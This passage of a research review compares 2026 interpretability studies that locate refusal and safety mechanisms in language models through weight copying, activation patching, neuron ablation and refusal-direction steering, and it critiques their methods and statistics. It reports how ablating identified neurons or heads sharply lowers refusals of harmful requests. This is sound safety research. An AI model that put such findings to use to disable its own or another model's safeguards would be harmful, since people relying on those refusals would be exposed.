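Li and colleagues suggest that their results may arise because no well-defined safety region exists, or because current methods cannot find it reliably. They also suggest that safety may depend on different parts of the model for different inputs, or that other neurons may compensate when one region is constrained. They describe their study as a test of consistency, not a refutation of the methods' reported effects on safety.

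The first explanation is right if a safety region must have exact boundaries that do not depend on the data. It goes too far if it means that the datasets identify unrelated parameters, because the overlaps are many orders of magnitude above chance. The second explanation is plausible for SNIP, which used 128 examples and a linear approximation. Repeating the search with much larger samples would test it. Sampling noise would have caused most of the disagreement if the overlap approached 1, but if it levelled off well below 1, the remaining differences would come from the datasets themselves.

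A third explanation is that the model has a common core of safety parameters, with edges that vary from one dataset to another. Li and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that a safety region could be a rough area without a precise boundary. This explanation fits the stable middle layers with unstable limits, and the smaller drop when a new dataset came from a familiar source. If it is right, parameters found with all of the first nine datasets should reappear with a tenth from a new source much more often than parameters found with only one or two.

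Such a core would not by itself be a separable safety subsystem, because at least 46% to 88% of the common parameters, depending on which of the four cases above is considered, also matter for ordinary requests. The most stable part of a safety region therefore tends to be the least specific to safety. The smaller group of common parameters outside the utility region is the better candidate. Researchers would still have to show that this group meets the first two criteria, because recurring across datasets does not show that a parameter affects refusals.

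Li and colleagues worry that unstable regions will make it hard to protect safety by freezing parameters. Despite the instability, a developer could still freeze every weight found with any of the datasets. For ten SNIP regions that each contain 1% of the weights and have an overlap of 0.29, this would freeze at most 2.8% of the weights. A greater difficulty is that freezing may not work even when the right weights are found. Wei and colleagues found that freezing high-scoring safety weights preserved refusals only when the fine-tuning was very light, and they suggest that further training can create routes around the frozen weights.

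## Where studies of refusal place it in the model

The comparison of safety regions across ten datasets tested each method only against itself. Five studies from August and September 2026 use different methods to locate refusal, and some use the same or closely related models, which allows a limited comparison between methods.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counted how many harmful requests the second model refused. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts, first for a layer's whole residual stream and then for single heads and MLP blocks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied vision-language models, which take images as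 well as text. They used probes to shortlist neurons, then replaced each one's activation with its average on safe requests.

The other two studies chose components by what they do in the unmodified model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, selected neurons that are more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for heads that attend to a harmful word, and for heads and neurons whose outputs point in a refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's internal states when it refuses and when it answers.

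| Study | Models | Unit scored | Method | Location named | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Two pairs with 7–8 billion parameters, one Qwen-based and one Llama-based | Sets of weights, down to single layers | Copying weights between models | MLP weights, especially in layers 8–11 | Repeat with 100 harmful prompts, Qwen-based pair only |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, each trained in three ways | Layers, then heads and MLP blocks | Activation patching, then attribution patching, then exact patching | Late layers; the top component is an MLP block in eight of nine models | Resampling prompts; steering |
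| Li and colleagues | Ten vision-language models, 2–32 billion parameters | Single channels in MLP blocks and attention outputs | Probe, then mean-activation patching, in three rounds | 48–130 neurons per model, mostly in middle-layer MLP blocks | Ablating the whole group on held-out and new prompts |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B | MLP neurons | Statistical tests on activations | Peak at layers 12–16 in the Llama models and 15–21 in Qwen2.5-7B | Fixing the neurons at their average values on harmful requests |
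| Chu and colleagues | Six models, 4–8 billion parameters | Heads and MLP neurons | Attention to harmful words; projection onto a refusal direction | Detection heads in early and middle layers; safety neurons and refusal heads later | Zero ablation, activation patching and strengthening the components |

### Different layers in related models

Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, appears in three of the studies. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train it to refuse: imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning), imitating answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and comparing preferred answers with rejected ones. They also measured the size of the refusal direction relative to that of the residual stream in each layer.

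| Study | What it measured | Layers with the strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Refusals gained by copying four layers of MLP weights | 8–11 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Number of neurons selected for their activity on harmful requests | 12–16 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Relative size of the refusal direction, in two of the three versions | 22–27 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Component with the largest patching effect, in all three versions | 29–31 |

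None of these ranges overlap, but the difference in methods is only one possible reason. The studies also used different versions of the model, and training can change which component ranks highest. In the three versions that Nguyen and colleagues trained, the highest-ranked components were head 25 in layer 30, the MLP block in layer 31 and the MLP block in layer 29.

The last two rows are better evidence that the methods disagree, because both measures come from the same models. The measures also disagree in Gemma-2-9B after supervised fine-tuning, where the refusal direction was largest in layers 27–31 while patching had its strongest effects in layers 37–41. In the version of Qwen3-8B that learned to reason first, however, both measures were highest in layers 31–35.

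Two studies of 28-layer Qwen models also partly agree. Zhao and colleagues found most of their neurons in layers 15–21 of Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Zong and colleagues favoured layers 8–11 in a related pair of models. But when Zong and colleagues copied half the layers at once, copying the second half produced 44 refusals out of 100, and copying the first half, which includes layers 8–11, produced 24. The location therefore depends on how many layers are copied at once, even with the same method and pair of models.

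### Copying weights

For each test, Zong and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. In the larger test on the Qwen-based pair, copying all the MLP weights produced refusals on 61 of 100 requests, compared with 8 for copying all the attention weights. However, MLP blocks contain most of a model's parameters, so the MLP swap also replaced more weights.

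The case for layers 8–11 is weaker. Zong and colleagues searched for the best sequence of four-layer blocks on three sets of 30 prompts for each pair of models. All six searches picked layers 8–11 first, but in four of them these layers produced only one more refusal than the next-best block. In the other two, they tied with other blocks, once because no block produced any refusals, and Zong and colleagues broke the ties by counting other safe answers. In the test with 100 prompts, layers 8–11 produced 13 refusals and layers 20–23 produced 11, a difference that could easily be chance.

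The blocks also interact. In the Llama-based pair, copying each of the eight blocks separately produced 3 refusals in total on one prompt set, but copying all eight together produced 21, which resembles an AND gate. In the Qwen-based pair, adding the last block lowered refusals from 64 to 61. Ranking blocks individually is therefore a poor guide to which combination produces the behaviour.

This method finds weights that can transfer refusal to a model that lacks it, so it cannot find a component that both models already share. For example, if both models learned to recognize dangerous requests in pre-training, and safety training taught only one of them to refuse, copying weights would not reveal the components used for recognition.

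### Patching the residual stream

The late peak that Nguyen and colleagues found is weak evidence about which layers determine whether a model refuses. Replacing the whole residual stream at one layer carries over everything the layers up to that point have computed. After the last layer, only the conversion to logits remains, so a patch that covers the final token must reproduce the other prompt's output at that token. This method would therefore produce high scores in late layers for almost any behaviour.

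Nguyen and colleagues used that peak to decide where to look for components. They ran attribution patching only in the five layers with the highest patching scores, then exactly patched the MLP blocks and the five top-ranked heads. This search could not reveal disagreements between gradient estimates and exact patching in the other layers, or an important head that the gradients had ranked too low. They defend the restriction by arguing that early layers would reflect ideas about harm inherited from pre-training, but this assumes that early and later layers have different roles, which a wider search could have tested.

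Even within these layers, the gradient estimate and the exact effect often had opposite signs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because attribution patching captures only direct effects, but the gradient passes back through every later layer, so it includes indirect effects to first order. The reversals could instead come from curvature, which caused the sign error in the earlier saturating example.

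Some rankings are also more stable than others. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rank correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.93 for the version of Gemma that reasons before answering, but 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 after preference training. In the latter two versions, all the tested components had similar effects, so naming one as the most important means little. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the same preference-trained model twice, and its response to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance, which is another source of noise.

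Nguyen and colleagues used steering to compare the layers that the two measures had picked. In the version of Gemma that reasons before answering, adding the refusal direction in layers 22–26 cut the share of harmful requests answered from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it in five layers chosen by patching cut the share only from 38.0% to 32.8%. This shows only that the earlier layers are better places to control refusal. They had left out layers 36 and 37, where the direction was among the largest, because those layers overlapped with the late patching plateau.

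### Repeating the search after ablation

Li and colleagues avoided zero ablation because it can do unrelated damage. Instead, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average on safe requests, to test what would happen if the neuron responded as it does to a safe request. They measured the change in the probability that the answer would begin with a standard refusal phrase, and compared it with the effects of patching 300 control neurons.

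To check that patched states stayed close to normal ones, they patched one neuron at a time and found that the size of the residual stream changed by less than 0.5% on average. But most neurons contribute too little to the stream for any replacement to change it much, so this result is little evidence that the mean is a better replacement than zero.

Because self-repair can hide a neuron's effect, Li and colleagues fixed the neurons from the first round at their safe averages and ran the search again, then repeated the process once more. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the final group. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. In Gemma-4-31B, they found 64, 29 and 30, so the search was still finding new neurons at about the same rate when it stopped.

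Some of the later neurons may be backups that became active after the first ablation, but others may just not have been tested in the first round. The probe shortlisted 1,800 to 2,300 neurons per model, and Li and colleagues patched at most 500 in each round. Removing confirmed neurons from the pool allows the next candidates to be tested, whether or not the ablation changed their behaviour. Comparing each later neuron's effect before and after the first ablation would separate the two groups.

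Ablating all the neurons from the three rounds lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out harmful requests and by 2 to 21 on a new dataset. Some of the drop reflects a change in wording. In Gemma-4-31B, stock refusal phrases became 23.5 points less common on the new dataset, but refusals as judged by another model fell by only 2 points, because the model often still declined in different words. Scoring neurons by the first word of a standard refusal makes this result more likely. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the two measures fell by 22.5 and 21 points, which is much better evidence that the ablation affected the decision to refuse.

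When the text of the request was neutral and only the image was harmful, the same search confirmed far fewer neurons, between 0 and 9 per model, and ablating them had no consistent effect on new images. Ablating the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful images by 20 points on average. Refusal of images may be spread over many neurons with small individual effects, which a search that patches one neuron at a time would miss.

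### Detecting harm and carrying out refusal

A model could refuse in two stages, first recognizing that a request is harmful and then producing a refusal. Ordinary patching has trouble separating these stages, and Jiao and colleagues argued something similar about conflicting examples. Replacing a harm detector's activation with its value on a harmless request removes the signal that would trigger a refusal in later layers, so the detector scores highly even if it plays no part in producing the refusal itself.

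Chu and colleagues therefore used a different test for each stage. They wrote pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", and looked for heads whose attention from the last token to that word was greater in the harmful version. These are the detection heads. For refusal heads they calculated

score = average over refusals of (what the head writes) · (refusal direction in that layer)

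and scored safety neurons in the same way. The detection heads were mostly in early and middle layers, and the refusal heads came later.

The refusal score uses only the head's output during refusals, so it does not separate a constant signal from one that differs between refusing and answering. Suppose one head writes 3 units along the direction in both cases, and another writes 2 units when the model refuses and none when it answers. The first head scores higher, although only the second contributes to the difference between the two cases. The score also favours late layers if the refusal direction grows along with the residual stream. Nguyen and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the average size of the stream, but the score used by Chu and colleagues has no such correction.

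Chu and colleagues tested the link between the stages by zeroing the detection heads. This made the refusal heads write less along the refusal direction in all six models, while zeroing random heads had little effect. They then swapped only the detection heads' outputs between paired requests. The table shows how much of the gap in the refusal heads' output each swap explained.

| Model | Harmless values in a harmful request | Harmful values in a harmless request |
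|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

In five models, the swaps are good evidence that the detection heads influence the refusal heads. Inserting the harmful signal always had a larger effect than removing it. An OR gate behaves this way, so other components may also detect harm and keep the refusal heads active when the selected heads receive harmless values.

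In LLaMA-3, zero ablation and patching lead to different conclusions about the detection heads. Zeroing these heads weakens the refusal heads' output, but giving them values from harmless requests changes almost nothing. The detection heads may send a largely constant signal that the refusal heads need, as Yavuz's capital-city neurons did for a different behaviour. Chu and colleagues suggest instead that the route from detection to refusal is more diffuse in this model or partly bypasses these heads. Comparing the detection heads' average outputs on harmful and neutral requests would help decide between these explanations. Both experiments measure the refusal heads' output rather than whether the model refuses.

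### What agreement on the middle layers means

Li et al. and Zhao et al. both find safety neurons mainly in the middle layers, where earlier work found that the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests diverge. All three studies start by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, so their results could agree simply because the middle layers represent what a request is about.

Zhao and colleagues report that harmful and harmless requests produce statistically different activity in almost every neuron. They therefore rank the neurons and keep a fixed number, usually 1,000 or 2,500. Their tests limit the share of selected neurons whose activity does not really differ between the two sets of prompts, but a real difference need not have anything to do with refusing. They also exclude neurons that respond strongly to exam questions, using

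ρ = (average on exam questions − average on harmless requests) / (average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests)

A neuron with averages of 1 on harmless requests, 3 on harmful ones and 1.5 on exam questions has ρ = 0.25 and passes the cut-off of 0.5. If its exam average were 2.5, ρ would be 0.75 and the neuron would fail. The cut-off removes many general-purpose neurons, but a neuron that responds to any mention of crime, including in a history lesson, could still pass.

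Fixing the selected neurons at their average values on harmful requests made the models refuse more often, including when the request was harmless. With 2,500 neurons fixed throughout, Llama-3.1-8B refused 31.3% of ordinary benchmark questions, up from none. The neurons can therefore trigger refusal, but the main experiments do not remove them to test whether the model needs them to refuse.

Li and colleagues labelled requests by whether the model refused them, to try to avoid detecting only the requests' subject matter. But they kept only harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered, so the labels still match harmful and safe exactly. Including harmful requests that the model answered and safe ones that it refused would let a probe distinguish refusal from harmfulness.

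Their ablation is stronger evidence of a specialized role. In the seven models they tested on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, removing the text neurons changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so these neurons matter more for refusing than for answering exam questions. They may still be harm detectors that the model also uses to discuss or classify dangerous material. Asking the ablated model whether a request is harmful would test this. If it still answered correctly, the neurons would be more likely to be specific to refusal.

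The neurons are also not a complete safety subsystem. Ablating them lowered refusals of direct harmful requests from 93% to 6% in Qwen3-VL-2B, but only from 98% to 90% in Qwen3.5-9B. The weight swaps are even less selective. In the Qwen-based pair, the MLP weights that transferred the most refusals of harmful requests also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless ones, although Zong and colleagues chose those prompts to reveal differences between the two models.

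### The missing crossed test

None of the five studies uses several localization methods to score the same components for the same refusal behaviour in one model and then compares the full results. The existing comparisons are partial. Nguyen and colleagues compare two rankings of layers, and Chu and colleagues test one set of heads with two interventions.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a probe-based selection on three of the same models. In Llama-2-7B, fixing 3,589 neurons chosen by the probe reduced harmful answers to adversarial prompts from 43.0% to 3.3%, and fixing 2,503 neurons chosen by their own tests reduced them to 0.8%. They do not report how many neurons the two sets share, so the similar results do not show whether the methods found the same neurons.

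Li and colleagues also compare neurons with directions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the five directions in one layer that best separate harmful from safe text lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered them by 7. They conclude that text safety is concentrated in a few directions, but the effect could also have levelled off at 7 points because this layer's directions contribute little to refusal. The conclusion is better supported in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, where removing five directions lowered refusals by 48 points and removing 50 lowered them by 52.

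### Whether safety and reasoning compete

If separate safety and reasoning circuits competed, weakening one should strengthen the other. None of the five studies tests this directly. Nguyen and colleagues come closest by comparing models trained to refuse with and without written reasoning. In all three model families, training with reasoning produced the refusal direction that differed most from the other two.

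In the reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen, the component with the largest effect was an MLP block that opposed refusal. Nobody tested whether either block contributes to reasoning, so this result does not show that reasoning competes with refusal. These versions also write out a judgement before they answer, often stating that the request is harmful. Late components may be responding to that written judgement, so a change in location does not necessarily mean that a new reasoning circuit has displaced an older safety circuit.

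The steering results are no clearer. Steering the fine-tuned Llama model towards refusal lowered its MMLU accuracy from 35.5% to 0%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, either because it refused or because its output had broken down. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed under the same kind of steering.

Chu and colleagues found that strengthening their safety components lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.1 to 3.7 points, which could reflect either mild competition or general disruption. Li and colleagues removed safety neurons, which is a more useful comparison because accuracy should improve if there is competition. It rose by no more than 0.3 points and fell slightly in some models. This is limited evidence against competition, because MMLU tests knowledge as well as reasoning and the result applies only to the neurons they removed.
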